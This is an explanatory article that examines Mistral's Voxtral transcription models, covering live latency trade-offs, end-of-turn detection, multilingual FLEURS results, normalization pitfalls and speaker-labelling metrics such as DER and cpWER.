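| Voxtral Realtime | 2,400 ms | 7.72 | 6.93 | 6.73 | 10.47 |
| Scribe v2 Realtime | Not comparable | 7.33 | 7.43 | 8.34 | 20.85 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | Not comparable | 7.93 | 7.97 | 7.95 | 12.85 |
| Whisper | Offline | 8.39 | 7.97 | 8.23 | 14.25 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 | Offline | 7.27 | 7.11 | 5.90 | 8.07 |

The first few hundred milliseconds of delay reduce errors the most. On FLEURS, increasing the delay from 240 to 480 milliseconds lowers the error rate by about two percentage points, but lowering it by another two takes almost two more seconds. The error rate rises quickly at delays below 240 milliseconds, and vLLM lists it as 12.60% at 160 milliseconds.

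*Voxtral Realtime* says in its abstract that the model "matches offline transcription quality at sub-second latency". Compared with Mistral's own offline model, this is true for long English recordings, where the live model's error rate at 960 milliseconds was practically the same (7.13% against 7.11%). It is not true across languages, where the live model at the same delay made 30% more errors on FLEURS and almost 50% more on Common Voice. The claim holds up better against Whisper, an older and weaker model. The February model was close to Whisper at 480 milliseconds and beat it in all four columns at 960.

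Short delays add more errors when the audio is noisy. On CHiME-4, a set of English recordings with background noise from places such as buses and cafés, the error rate fell from 18.07% at a delay of 240 milliseconds to 12.18% at 2,400 milliseconds, compared with 10.42% for the offline model. On clean audiobook recordings, the same increase in delay reduced the error rate only from 2.49% to 1.82%.

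The table shows how accurate other companies' live services were, but not how accurate they were at the same speed, because each service defines its delay differently and the real wait varies with the audio. Scribe v2 Realtime was more accurate than the February model at every delay on short English clips, but less accurate on Common Voice, even at the February model's 240-millisecond delay.

The team could compare open models more fairly because their delays are known. On long English recordings, Nvidia's open model Nemotron Streaming had an error rate of 14.29% at a delay of 560 milliseconds, while the February model had 7.73% at 480 milliseconds. The English model built on the original Delayed Streams Modeling had an error rate of 7.72%, but needed a delay of 2,500 milliseconds.

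### Results for Realtime 3

*Voxtral 3* (Fernandez, 2026), an article for the web agency DualMedia, gives two of Mistral's launch figures for the new model, Realtime 3. Its word error rate on FLEURS-35, a version of the FLEURS benchmark, was 7.4% at a delay of 240 milliseconds and 5.7% at 2,400 milliseconds. The benchmark's name suggests that the average covers 35 languages.

Both figures are lower than the February model's 10.80% and 6.73%, but the two models' averages cover different languages, so the difference doesn't directly measure the improvement. It is safer to compare each model with itself. The February model made 60% more errors at the short delay than at the long one, while Realtime 3 made only 30% more. The new model therefore seems to lose much less accuracy at the short delay, which is probably the more useful improvement for voice agents.

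Mistral advertises delays below 500 milliseconds, according to TrustList, a software directory. The February model made fewer errors with longer delays, and about half of that improvement came by 480 milliseconds. If the same is true of Realtime 3, its error rate at that delay would be around 6.5%. This estimate is an average and may hide large differences between languages.

Realtime 3 covers 45 languages and dialects, up from 13 languages in February, but the offline models, Mini and Small, cover 53 languages. They also remain more accurate. Mini's error rate on FLEURS averages about 4.5% over a longer list of 45 languages, and Mini is cheaper than Realtime 3. Mini or Small is the better choice for anyone who can wait until the recording ends.

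#### Telephone calls

All the FLEURS figures come from people reading sentences aloud, and phone calls are harder. Fernandez points out that telephones often transmit 8,000 sound measurements a second, while Mistral's kit for voice agents is designed for 48,000. A gateway can convert the signal, but it can't restore the high frequencies the phone line removed, which help distinguish sounds such as "s" and "f". Good performance in a web browser demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform on the phone.

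In the February results, at a delay of 480 milliseconds, the model had an error rate of 2.08% on clean audiobooks, but 11.90% on Switchboard and 13.59% on CallHome, two collections of telephone conversations. The phone line explains only part of this difference, because people on the phone also hesitate, restart sentences and speak less clearly than someone reading a book aloud.

### Has the speaker finished?

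The simplest way to detect the end of a turn is voice activity detection, which checks whether anyone is speaking and treats a long enough silence as the end. It is hard to choose how long that silence should be. A system that ends turns too early cuts callers off. It can also split a phone number in two, according to the documentation of AssemblyAI, which sells a competing live model.

No single length of silence works for everyone, because people pause in the middle of sentences. LiveKit's *Using a transformer to improve end of turn detection* gives the example of someone who says "I understand your point, but…" and then stops to think. A silence detector would end the turn there, while a human listener would keep waiting. LiveKit makes software for live audio and video, and Mistral built its voice agent kit on that software.

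In a similar case from the demonstration in Mistral's October announcement, a caller says "4402... sorry, 4420 1187". If the agent ended the turn during the first pause, it would try to look up 4402. A reference number could have four digits, so the agent couldn't tell from the words alone whether the caller had finished. The caller's tone might help, since people often keep their pitch level when they intend to go on.

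#### A second output for the end of a turn

Realtime 3 uses a separate output to decide whether a speaker's turn has ended. A language model normally ends in a "head", a final layer that turns its internal vectors into probabilities for the next token. Mistral added a standalone head that makes what it calls semantic voice activity predictions, which the system then converts into a decision about the turn.

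The prediction is "semantic" because, according to Le Recul, Realtime 3 combines acoustic cues with the meaning of the sentence. For example, a pause after "Can you book it for" probably means that the caller is thinking, while the same pause after "Can you book it for me?" probably means that it is the agent's turn. The design makes combining them fairly easy, because the model's internal vectors already contain information about both the sound and the words.

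A separate head also keeps the prediction from taking up a place in the text, where the decoder can write only one token per step. In principle, the head could recognize the end of a turn before the decoder writes the last word.

The February model had no built-in turn detector. The guidance from Vision Agents, a framework for building voice and video agents, is to add a separate one, such as Smart Turn or Vogent, when using Voxtral. With a built-in detector, developers have one fewer model to run and keep in sync with the transcript.

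#### Fitting into one second

Mistral says that its voice agents complete each turn in under a second, partly by running the stages at the same time. With a delay of 480 milliseconds, a final word of three pieces takes 720 milliseconds to appear in full, as in the "eczema" example. That would leave 280 milliseconds for the language model to start its answer and for the speech model to start saying it. A delay of 2,400 milliseconds wouldn't fit within a second unless the system took a shortcut.

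Feeding the model silence faster than real time once the turn has ended could make the last words appear sooner, because the decoder would run through its remaining waiting steps as fast as the hardware allows. This only works if the end-of-turn detector is right. If the caller starts speaking again, the model has already written the last words without the audio that followed.

Waiting for silence alone would use up much of the second. LiveKit's documentation says its software waits 0.5 to 3 seconds after speech by default before it confirms that a turn has ended. The wait is shorter when developers use LiveKit's own turn detector, because the software then needs less silence to confirm the end of a turn.

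#### How rivals detect the end of a turn

Live models and agent kits from other companies also use the meaning of the words to judge whether a speaker has finished. AssemblyAI says that when a speaker pauses, its Universal-3.6 Pro Realtime uses what they have said so far, including whether it ends in something that may continue, such as part of a phone number.

The full version of LiveKit's detector also receives the agent's last message, which a head on a transcription model probably doesn't. The message helps it detect whether the caller has finished. Four digits and a pause could well be an unfinished answer to "What's the reference number?" but are almost certainly the whole answer to "What year was that?" The detector also takes into account how long the caller has been speaking.

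In its post on solving end-of-turn detection, LiveKit says this detector had the best results of any model it evaluated, in English and 13 other languages. The company now considers the problem solved for agents built on its software. LiveKit ran the comparison itself, so its claim warrants the same caution as Mistral's claims about its own models.

A fair comparison of detectors has to report both how often they interrupt people and how long they take to respond, because any detector can improve one by worsening the other. One that always waits three seconds will rarely interrupt anyone, but callers will think the line has gone dead. The right balance depends on the task, so an agent that takes down card numbers should wait longer than one that asks yes-or-no questions.

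### Does Realtime 3 label speakers?

Realtime 3 probably does not label speakers. The table in Mistral's audio documentation lists speaker labels for Mini but not for Realtime 3, whose listed features are turn detection and the adjustable delay. The February model couldn't label speakers either, as Mistral warned developers not to combine live transcription with the `diarize` setting. The documentation's introduction is less clear because it mentions speaker labels and live streams in the same sentence, which could be read to mean that every Voxtral 3 transcription model offers both.

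Some competitors can label speakers live, including Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe, from September 2026. This is harder than labelling a finished recording, because the model has to identify who is speaking from a few words, before it has heard much of each voice. An offline model can use the whole conversation to work out how many people took part.

Realtime 3's lack of speaker labels matters little for a voice agent, which usually has only one caller, but it matters more for live captions of meetings, court hearings or panel discussions. If each participant has their own microphone, a developer can run a separate Realtime 3 session for each one and label the text by microphone. With a single shared microphone, the simplest option is to show unlabelled captions live and send the recording to Mini or Small afterwards for a transcript with speaker labels.

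## How accurate is it across more than 50 languages?

In Mistral's main multilingual test, Small makes about four errors per 100 words, averaged over 45 languages. Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 does equally well, and the other five models in the comparison, including Mini, do worse. The test consists of short sentences that people read aloud, so most real recordings will produce more errors.

### The FLEURS test

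The test is FLEURS, a collection of recordings in 102 languages. Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022) built it from 2,009 English Wikipedia sentences already translated into the other languages. They had three native speakers of each language read every sentence aloud. Other workers checked the recordings against the text, and the team discarded those that didn't match. In the first version, this left about a fifth of the sentences with no recording.

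The test set has 350 sentences. Its speakers don't appear in the training recordings, so a model can't do well just by having learned their voices. Mistral says there are about three hours of test recordings per language. That is roughly 16,000 words, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in a single language is only about 16 words.

The sentences are translations of one another, so the subject matter is about equally hard in every language. If a model does worse in Telugu than in Dutch, the reason is probably the language, the recordings or the model's training.

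Mistral's average includes only the 45 languages that all seven models support, each with equal weight. Mistral scores four languages by character, including Korean. Korean has spaces, but Conneau and colleagues note that transcribers use them irregularly, which would produce false word errors.

### Which languages does it support?

These are the 45 languages in the average:

| Group | Languages |
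|---|---|
| Official EU languages (21) | Bulgarian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English, Estonian, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hungarian, Italian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Slovak, Slovenian, Spanish, Swedish |
| Other European languages (6) | Catalan, Icelandic, Macedonian, Norwegian, Russian, Ukrainian |
| Middle East (3) | Arabic, Persian, Turkish |
| South Asia (7) | Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu |
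| East and Southeast Asia (8) | Chinese, Filipino, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese |

Mistral's October announcement says the model supports 50 languages, including 24 official EU languages, which would be all of them. Its December post says 53, including 22 official EU languages.

The list of 45 lacks three of the 24: Croatian, Irish and Maltese. The December figures are probably correct, since they come from the later and more technical post. If so, Mistral supports exactly one of these three, most likely Croatian, which has the most speakers. Anyone who needs Irish or Maltese should test the model before relying on the October claim.

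The average covers only 45 languages, so it isn't evidence of accuracy across "more than 50". By the December count, it leaves out eight languages that Mistral supports, each of which at least one rival doesn't. It also skews towards Europe, where 27 of the 45 languages come from, and includes none of the 20 sub-Saharan African languages in FLEURS.

### The results

Mistral tested each model twice, once with the language forced and once with the model inferring it from the sound. These are the average error rates, in percent:

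| Model | Language forced | Language inferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 4.5 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Scribe v2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT Transcribe | 5.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 1.1 |

The figures come from Mistral's October chart, which gives two for each model. This table lists the lower one as the forced figure, on the assumption that giving a model the correct language should not make it less accurate. Otherwise, six of the seven models would have done worse when given the language, which is hard to believe.

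"State of the art" here means that none of the other six models had a lower average than Small. Small ties with Microsoft's model for first place in both settings, to the nearest tenth of a point. The October chart already showed the tie, and Le Recul complained at the time that the full charts didn't support several of Mistral's claims to first place.

Mistral ranks Mini third in both settings. The ranking is clear when the models have to infer the language, but in the forced setting Mini and Gemini have the same rounded score. Mini makes one more error than Small in every 200 words, a difference many customers would hardly notice for clear speech on everyday subjects.

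### Why does guessing the language cost some models more?

If the model misidentifies the language, the error affects everything it writes afterwards, so it tends to spoil most of the clip's transcript. The model may even use the wrong alphabet.

*Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the recognizer wrote Kurdish in Arabic script but the correct transcripts were in Latin script. Not one word matched in 1,722 clips, and the word error rate was 111.7%. The study treats this result as a baseline for scoring, not as a measure of how well the system recognized the speech. Converting the output to Latin script turned some of the supposed errors into matches.

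Transcribing a clip in the wrong language produces so many errors that a small number of these clips can explain the gaps in the table. If every such clip had an error rate of 100%, Gemini would lose 1.6 points by misidentifying the language of about one clip in 60, and Small would lose 0.1 points by misidentifying about one in 1,000. The true rates of misidentification may be higher, because output in a wrong but related language can still contain many correct words.

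The failures may also be concentrated in a few languages. The average covers 45 languages, so an extra 72 points in just one would account for Gemini's whole loss. Speakers of that language would then find the inferred setting almost useless, though most Gemini users would never see the problem.

Closely related languages are the most likely to cause errors. In 2022, Conneau and colleagues trained two models to identify the languages in FLEURS. The better model for each region identified the language correctly about 90% of the time for the East Asian group and 85% for Western Europe, but only 52% for South Asia. The researchers attributed this partly to the diversity of languages in some regions and partly to the lack of training data. In their separate transcription test, the models often wrote Urdu in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, because the two languages sound so similar. A Hindi reader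 could have understood much of the output, but a scoring program would count almost every word as wrong.

Confusing two languages causes fewer transcription errors when they share an alphabet and many spellings. A model that mistakes Malay for Indonesian, for example, will still write many words correctly.

Scribe is evidence that having more languages to choose from isn't the main cause of these mistakes. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists 99 languages for the previous version of Scribe, and the new version is no less accurate when it has to infer the language. Differences in training are a more likely cause, though the averages alone can't confirm it.

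Small and Mini are almost as accurate on clips like these when the language is left unset. Setting it helps Gemini and GPT Transcribe more. However, each FLEURS clip contains a full sentence in one language. A voice message of two or three words contains much less speech from which to identify the language, so leaving it unset could reduce every model's accuracy more on such messages.

### What can the average hide?

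Two models with the same average, such as Small and Microsoft's, can still differ a lot from one language to the next. Consider two imaginary models, each tested on five languages:

| | Dutch | French | Polish | Thai | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Model B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 4% |

The two models have the same average, but Model B is twice as good in four languages and three times as bad in the fifth. Model B is the better choice for a company in Brussels, but Model A is better for one with customers in Hyderabad, where many people speak Telugu.

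With 45 languages, a weak one is even easier to miss. Small's average error rate of 4.0% is consistent with rates of 15% in both Telugu and Icelandic, as long as the other 43 languages average 3.5%. These two languages are only examples, and there is no particular reason to think Small is weak in them.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, breaks down the model's FLEURS results by language. The large-v2 version had an error rate of 7.3% in Catalan, 13.3% in Czech, 13.8% in Danish and 104.1% in Bengali. The average of these four is 34.6%, which isn't close to any of them. Without Bengali, it would be 11.5%.

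A few languages that the model transcribes very poorly may also explain much of the 14.9% error rate that Mistral reports for the newer Whisper large-v3. In Srivastav and colleagues' tests on German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, that model's error rates ranged from 3.3% to 6.6%. Those tests used other recordings as well as FLEURS, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a Spanish or German customer who switched from Whisper to Small would gain far less than the 11-point gap between them. The gain is probably largest in languages such as Hindi, where Mistral's first Small model made about a quarter as many errors as Whisper in 2025.

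The eight languages outside the average could be harder than the other 45, because each is missing from at least one competitor's list of supported languages. If Small's error rate were 10% in all eight, its average over the full 53 languages would be 4.9% instead of 4.0%. That would still be a good result, but the 45-language average shouldn't be treated as the average for all 53.

### How normalization changes the score

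A normalizer makes several kinds of changes, and each can lower the error rate. Suppose the correct transcript is "The theatre seats 200 people." and the model writes "Um, the theater seats two hundred people." The speaker did say "um", but the person who wrote the correct transcript left it out. An English normalizer might proceed like this:

| Step | Correct transcript | Model's transcript | Errors | WER |
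|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | The theatre seats 200 people. | Um, the theater seats two hundred people. | 5 | 100% |
| Remove capitals and punctuation | the theatre seats 200 people | um the theater seats two hundred people | 4 | 80% |
| Remove filler words | the theatre seats 200 people | the theater seats two hundred people | 3 | 60% |
| Use one spelling | the theater seats 200 people | the theater seats two hundred people | 2 | 40% |
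| Use one format for numbers | the theater seats 200 people | the theater seats 200 people | 0 | 0% |

Although the model recognized all the speech correctly, its word error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of these steps the evaluator applies.

The most common choice is the normalizer that OpenAI released with Whisper, which *mu-bench* (2026) calls the de facto standard. It handles English well, with rules for contractions and filler words, but does only basic cleaning in other languages. A correct transcript in French or Polish could therefore be scored like the fourth row, with two errors for a number that the model transcribed correctly.

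Adding number rules for every language takes a lot of work. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) compares normalization methods across several languages and finds Polish much harder than English because its words change form so much. For example, 200 is "dwieście" in some Polish sentences and "dwustu" in others, and a normalizer has to recognize both.

#### When removing marks changes the words

Whisper's normalizer can also distort text in languages other than English, because there it replaces every character that Unicode classes as a "mark" with a space. The Finnish "ä" is unaffected because the software stores the letter and its dots as a single character. But Hindi vowel signs are separate marks, so the normalizer replaces them with spaces even though they are an essential part of the word.

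The Hindi word for "day" is दिन (*din*), and the word for "donation" is दान (*dān*). They differ only in the vowel sign after the first consonant. When the normalizer replaces that sign with a space, both words become द न. A model that wrote "donation" when the speaker said "day" would be scored as correct. The program would also count two words instead of one, which changes the number it divides the errors by.

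*What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) criticized the normalizer for this reason and found the same problem in other scripts, including Bengali and Tamil. The error rates for all of these languages are therefore wrong. According to *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, earlier research on Indic scripts found that this kind of normalization makes models look better than they are. Seven of the 45 languages in Mistral's average use Indic scripts, so Mistral had a good reason not to rely on Whisper's normalizer.

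Keeping all marks wouldn't work either. Arabic writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels, so a transcript can be correct with or without them. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026), which tests whether models write in the right script, therefore removes these marks for Arabic, Persian, Pashto and Urdu. For Hindi, a normalizer should keep the vowel signs but treat a dot and a small curve above a letter as equal, because the same word can properly be spelled with either.

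### Did Mistral choose rules that suit its own model?

Mistral wrote the normalizer for its multilingual tests. One could object that a company selling a speech model shouldn't also decide which mistakes count.

The normalization rules could favor Mistral even if nobody intended it. Developers often improve a normalizer by reviewing the errors counted in scoring and adding a rule wherever the transcript was correct. If they mostly review their own model's errors, they will remove more of its false errors than of its rivals'. A rival that writes dates or percentages differently would keep losing points for correct transcripts.

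Mistral can reply that the code is open. Anyone can read the rules, look for ones that help Voxtral, and score the same transcripts with a different normalizer to see whether the ranking changes. *OpenWER* (2026) compared two existing normalizers in this way, one of them Whisper's, using 691,648 transcripts in 52 languages.

The reply is fairly strong because repeating the test is cheap. Three hours in each of 45 languages comes to about 135 hours of audio. At the launch price of $0.004 a minute, transcribing all of it with Small would cost around $32. FLEURS is also public, so a critic wouldn't need any data from Mistral.

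Missing rules are hard to spot even when the code is open. Someone has to know Kannada to notice that the Kannada rules overlook a common way of writing numbers. Small research teams have had this problem too. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) used number tables for Telugu and Odia that no native speaker had yet reviewed, so it warned readers not to compare its error rates in those languages with figures from elsewhere. It still considered comparisons between models within the study valid, since every model went through the same normalizer. That is true if the gaps in the rules are random, but not if they affect one model's writing style more than another's.

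No plausible choice of rules would close the gap between Small and Whisper. The tie with Microsoft is far less certain, because a bias of just 0.1 points towards Mistral would mean Microsoft's model is actually ahead. The same is true of Mini's tie with Gemini in the forced setting.

*mu-bench* comes with an open normalizer that uses a large language model instead of rules. This could cope with unusual formats that nobody wrote a rule for, but its decisions would be harder to inspect.

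### How hard are the recordings?

FLEURS is an easy test in several ways. Its speakers each read complete, edited encyclopedia sentences alone, so there are few of the false starts, interruptions and half-finished phrases of ordinary conversation. Some recordings do have background noise, which Conneau and colleagues kept where it occurred. Even read sentences can be much harder in other collections, as the first Voxtral Small's Arabic results on Common Voice showed.

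The clips are also short. They average about 12 seconds in the training set, according to *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024), and none is longer than 30 seconds, so each would fit into a single chunk for the encoder of the 2025 models. A good FLEURS score is therefore not evidence that Mini stays accurate through an hour-long meeting.

Another weakness is that the text is public. The sentences come from the published part of a translation test called FLoRes-101, and translations of them have been available online for years. The text models behind Small and Mini may have read some of these sentences during training. A decoder that already knows a sentence can fill in a word it didn't hear clearly. The same could be true of any rival built on a language model, so it's hard to say whether this helps Mistral in the ranking, but it could make all the error rates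 too low. (Developers can also train directly on the FLEURS training recordings, a more general problem with public benchmarks.)

FLEURS also covers only some varieties of each language. Its English is American and its Spanish is Latin American, so the scores are weak evidence of how well Small transcribes callers from Glasgow or Seville. A business with such callers would learn more by transcribing an hour of its own calls with two or three leading models and having someone correct the transcripts.

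## How well does it tell speakers apart?

Small and Mini make fewer errors than the five other systems in Mistral's test of transcripts with speaker labels. Small averages 18.4 errors per 100 words, and the closest competitor, from the diarization company pyannoteAI, averages 19.0. These figures include both wrong words and wrong speakers, so such a small lead doesn't show which system is better at telling voices apart.

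### Two ways to label speakers

The usual approach is a pipeline of separate programs. *CHiME-6 Challenge* (Watanabe, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical one, built as the baseline for a competition on transcribing dinner parties. A detector first finds the parts of the recording that contain speech. A neural network then turns each short piece of speech into a vector that describes the voice, so two pieces from the same person should get similar vectors. Next, a clustering program starts with every piece in its own group and keeps merging the most similar groups. Finally, a recognizer transcribes the pieces, and each piece gets its speaker label from its group. Other pipelines transcribe the whole recording separately, then align the transcript with the speaker labels so that each word goes to whoever was speaking at that moment.

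The clustering program needs a stopping point for merging. This was easy for the dinner party recordings, because each party had four people and the team gave the program that number. Meeting software usually has to estimate the number of speakers itself.

Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. If the detector misses a quick "no", the later steps can't recover it. Even if the detector finds it, a word that lasts a third of a second contains little information about the voice. *Sommelier* (2026), a paper on preparing conversations as training data, therefore scores segments of half a second or less separately, as a stress test. It found that Nvidia's Sortformer, a neural network that labels speakers without a separate clustering step, handled brief interjections better than the widely used pipeline Pyannote 3.1.

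Small and Mini are each a single model that writes speaker labels and times along with the words. *DiaScriber* (2026) describes a similar model that writes each segment as a start time, the words, an end time and a speaker label. *TagSpeech* (2026) lists several models of this kind, including SpeakerLM, that write who said what but not when.

A single model can use the meaning of the words as well as the sound of the voices to tell speakers apart. For example, the sentence after "Which cream was it?" probably comes from someone else, even if the two voices are alike. A pipeline that groups voices before transcribing them can't use that clue.

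The difficulty is giving someone who speaks in the second minute the same label when they speak again in the fiftieth. *Balancing ASR and diarization in end-to-end LLMs for multi-talker speech recognition* (2026) limited this problem by splitting meetings into segments of at most 50 seconds, whereas Mini accepts an hour at once. In the 2025 Voxtral design, the encoder processed each 30-second chunk separately, so only the decoder could match voices across chunks. If Mistral has kept that design, speaker labels depend heavily on how well the decoder handles long inputs.

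### Measuring errors in seconds

The traditional measure is the diarization error rate, or DER. A scoring program compares the system's timeline of who spoke when with a correct timeline and adds up the seconds that differ:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{T_{\text{missed}} + T_{\text{false}} + T_{\text{confused}}}{T_{\text{speech}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{missed}}$ is speech the system didn't detect, $T_{\text{false}}$ is silence or noise it marked as speech, and $T_{\text{confused}}$ is speech it assigned to the wrong person. $T_{\text{speech}}$ is the total speech time in the correct timeline.

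Suppose speaker A says "we ship on monday" from 0.0 to 1.2 seconds, and speaker B answers "no tuesday" from 1.4 to 2.2 seconds. The system finds all the speech but assigns "no", which lasts 0.3 seconds, to A. That is 0.3 seconds of confusion in 2.0 seconds of speech, so the DER is 15%.

### The case against timing

Mistral argues in its December post that timing-based measures have shortcomings and that transcript-based measures are better. Earlier research supports much of this.

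One problem is that people disagree about when speech starts and stops. Watanabe and colleagues scored one system's output against two versions of the correct timeline. Human annotators made the original version, and some of their segments included long pauses between words. For the other, the team used software to locate each word and began a new segment after any silence longer than 300 milliseconds. The system's DER was 62.0% on the annotators' timeline and 68.2% on the software's.

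Small timing errors that someone reading the transcript would rarely notice can make up much of a diarization error score. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (2025) compared five systems and found that missed speech was the main failure in all of them, mostly because they placed the start or end of speech slightly wrong.

Evaluators often deal with this by ignoring errors close to a boundary, but this tolerance window, or collar, can also hide real mistakes. In the example, a window of 0.25 seconds on each side of every boundary lowers the DER from 15% to 5%. A window of 0.3 seconds lowers it to zero because all of B's "no" is then ignored, although the transcript is still just as wrong. Short answers are the most likely to be ignored in this way, and they may be the important ones in a meeting.

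DER also gives no weight to the words, so three tenths of a second of "no" counts the same as three tenths of a second of "um". In a pipeline, the alignment step could still attach words to the wrong person even if the timeline were perfect. *Once more Diarization* (2024) points out that if two people talk at once and the system swaps their words, DER records no error, since both were speaking.

Even so, DER does rise when speaker labels are wrong. When von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues randomly swapped labels in a set of transcripts, DER rose about as quickly as a word-based measure did (*Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, 2025). Some users also need accurate times, such as a video editor who wants to cut out everything one guest said.

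### Counting words by speaker

Mistral's preferred measure is the concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate, or cpWER, which comes from the CHiME-6 competition. Watanabe and colleagues define it in three steps:

1. Join everything each speaker said into one long text, both in the correct transcript and in the system's.
2. Compute the word error rate for every possible way of matching the system's speakers to the real ones.
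3. Keep the lowest.

The matching is necessary because the system's labels are arbitrary, and "speaker 1" may be anyone. As a formula:

$$\text{cpWER} = \frac{\min_{\pi} \sum_{k} \text{errors}\big(R_k, H_{\pi(k)}\big)}{\sum_{k} |R_k|}$$

$R_k$ is the correct transcript for speaker $k$, $|R_k|$ is its length in words, and $H_{\pi(k)}$ is the system's transcript for the speaker label that the matching $\pi$ pairs with speaker $k$. If the system finds too few or too many speakers, the scoring program adds empty transcripts until both sides have the same number.

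This is the result for the same two speakers:

| Speaker | Correct | System | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | we ship on monday | we ship on monday no | 1 added word |
| B | no tuesday | tuesday | 1 missing word |

That makes two errors in six words, or 33%. Matching the labels the other way round would give nine errors, so the program keeps this matching. The ordinary word error rate is 0%, because the system wrote all six words correctly and in the right order.

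Four speakers can be matched to four labels in 24 ways, and ten speakers to ten labels in more than three million. *MeetEval* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2023), which is open scoring software, avoids trying them all. It compares each real speaker with each label, which takes only 100 comparisons for ten speakers, and then uses a standard algorithm to find the best combination.

A word assigned to the wrong speaker usually counts as two errors, because it is missing from one speaker's text and extra in another's. It can count as fewer, because the program treats a missing word and an extra word in the same place as one substitution. A cpWER of 18% therefore doesn't mean that 18% of the words are wrong.

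### The results

Mistral's October announcement gives these averages over five test sets:

| System | cpWER (%) |
|---|---|
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 18.4 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 18.6 |
| Pyannote Orchestrator (Precision 3) | 19.0 |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | 20.3 |
| Scribe v2 | 23.0 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 38.4 |

The clearest result is that the new Mini makes 40% fewer errors than Mistral's previous version, from February. Small has a much larger decoder but makes only two fewer errors per 1,000 words than Mini here, although its advantage is clearer on read sentences. Mini is probably good enough for ordinary meetings.

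The ranking differs from the one for read sentences. Gemini matched Mini on FLEURS when both were given the language, but has about twice Mini's error rate here. Wrong speaker labels or skipped speech in long recordings could explain the gap. Gemini may also be leaving out fillers and repeated words that the correct transcript includes, which can count as errors. The averages alone don't show which explanation is right.

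### Five sets of conversations

The recordings are much closer to real use than FLEURS, because people are talking to each other:

| Test set | Recordings | Language | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI-IHM | Meetings, recorded with a headset microphone for each person | English | Usually 4 |
| AMI-SDM | Meetings from the same collection, recorded with one distant microphone | English | Usually 4 |
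| Switchboard | Phone calls between strangers on a set topic | English | 2 |
| CallHome | Phone calls between relatives or friends | English | Usually 2 |
| AISHELL-4 | Meetings in conference rooms | Mandarin | 4 to 8 |

The five sets have equal weight, so AMI makes up two fifths of the average and phone calls another two fifths. The phone calls are hard to transcribe, but the system only has to separate two voices in each. AISHELL-4, the only set with more than about four people in a conversation, makes up the remaining fifth.

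It is also the only set that isn't in English, so the average is weak evidence about speaker labels in the other languages that Mistral supports. Even the model with the best overall results in *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, pyannoteAI's commercial model, had a DER of 6.6% in English, 8.3% in German and 14.3% in Spanish. The study attributes such gaps largely to a shortage of labelled recordings in some languages, which could affect Mistral's models too.

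Mistral used 30-minute versions of AMI and AISHELL-4 so that all the rival services could process them. Meetings in both collections typically last around half an hour, so this probably makes little difference to the ranking. But the test covers only half the length that Mini accepts. The model has more chances to mislabel a voice in a longer recording, especially if someone speaks again after 40 minutes of silence. People who record hour-long meetings may want to check the speaker labels in the second half.

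### Does a lower cpWER mean better speaker labels?

It may not, because cpWER adds recognition errors to speaker errors. A system that hears the words better can win even if it is worse at telling people apart. Consider two imaginary systems that transcribe the same 1,000 words:

| | Recognition errors | Words given to the wrong speaker | Total errors | cpWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 50, each counted twice | 180 | 18% |
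| System B | 130 | 30, each counted twice | 190 | 19% |

System A has the lower cpWER, but System B gives 40% fewer words to the wrong person.

This could well be true of Mistral and pyannoteAI, whose scores are just as close. Pyannote's entry appears to combine Precision 3, a diarization model, with a separate speech recognizer. If so, its score depends partly on that recognizer, and a better one could put pyannote ahead without any change to how it separates voices. It is also possible that Small is better at both recognizing speech and separating voices.

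Recognition errors probably make up a large part of all these scores. Mistral's live model from February, scored without speaker labels, made about 13 errors per 100 words on the phone calls at a half-second delay. Small should do better, but even a 9% error rate would be half of its average cpWER. Recognition also accounted for most of the errors on the dinner party recordings. When Watanabe and colleagues replaced the correct speaker segments with ones from their diarization program, the same recognizer's error rate rose from 61.2% to 77.9%, so diarization added about 17 of the 78 points.

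Von Neumann and colleagues propose a diarization-invariant cpWER, which lets the scoring program move each segment of the system's transcript to whichever speaker gives the fewest errors. Subtracting this score from the normal cpWER gives a rough estimate of the error caused by wrong speaker labels. In the "no tuesday" example, moving "no" back to B lowers the score from 33% to 0%, so the whole error comes from the label. The team warns against ranking systems by the corrected score alone, because a system could improve it by cutting its transcript into single words. Reported alongside cpWER, though, it would show whether Small's lead over pyannote comes from recognizing words or from labeling speakers more accurately.

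Small makes only six fewer errors than pyannote per 1,000 words, and Mini only four fewer. A three-percentage-point advantage on just one of the five test sets would produce Small's whole lead. The gaps to Scribe and Gemini are much larger, so they are less likely to depend on one test set.

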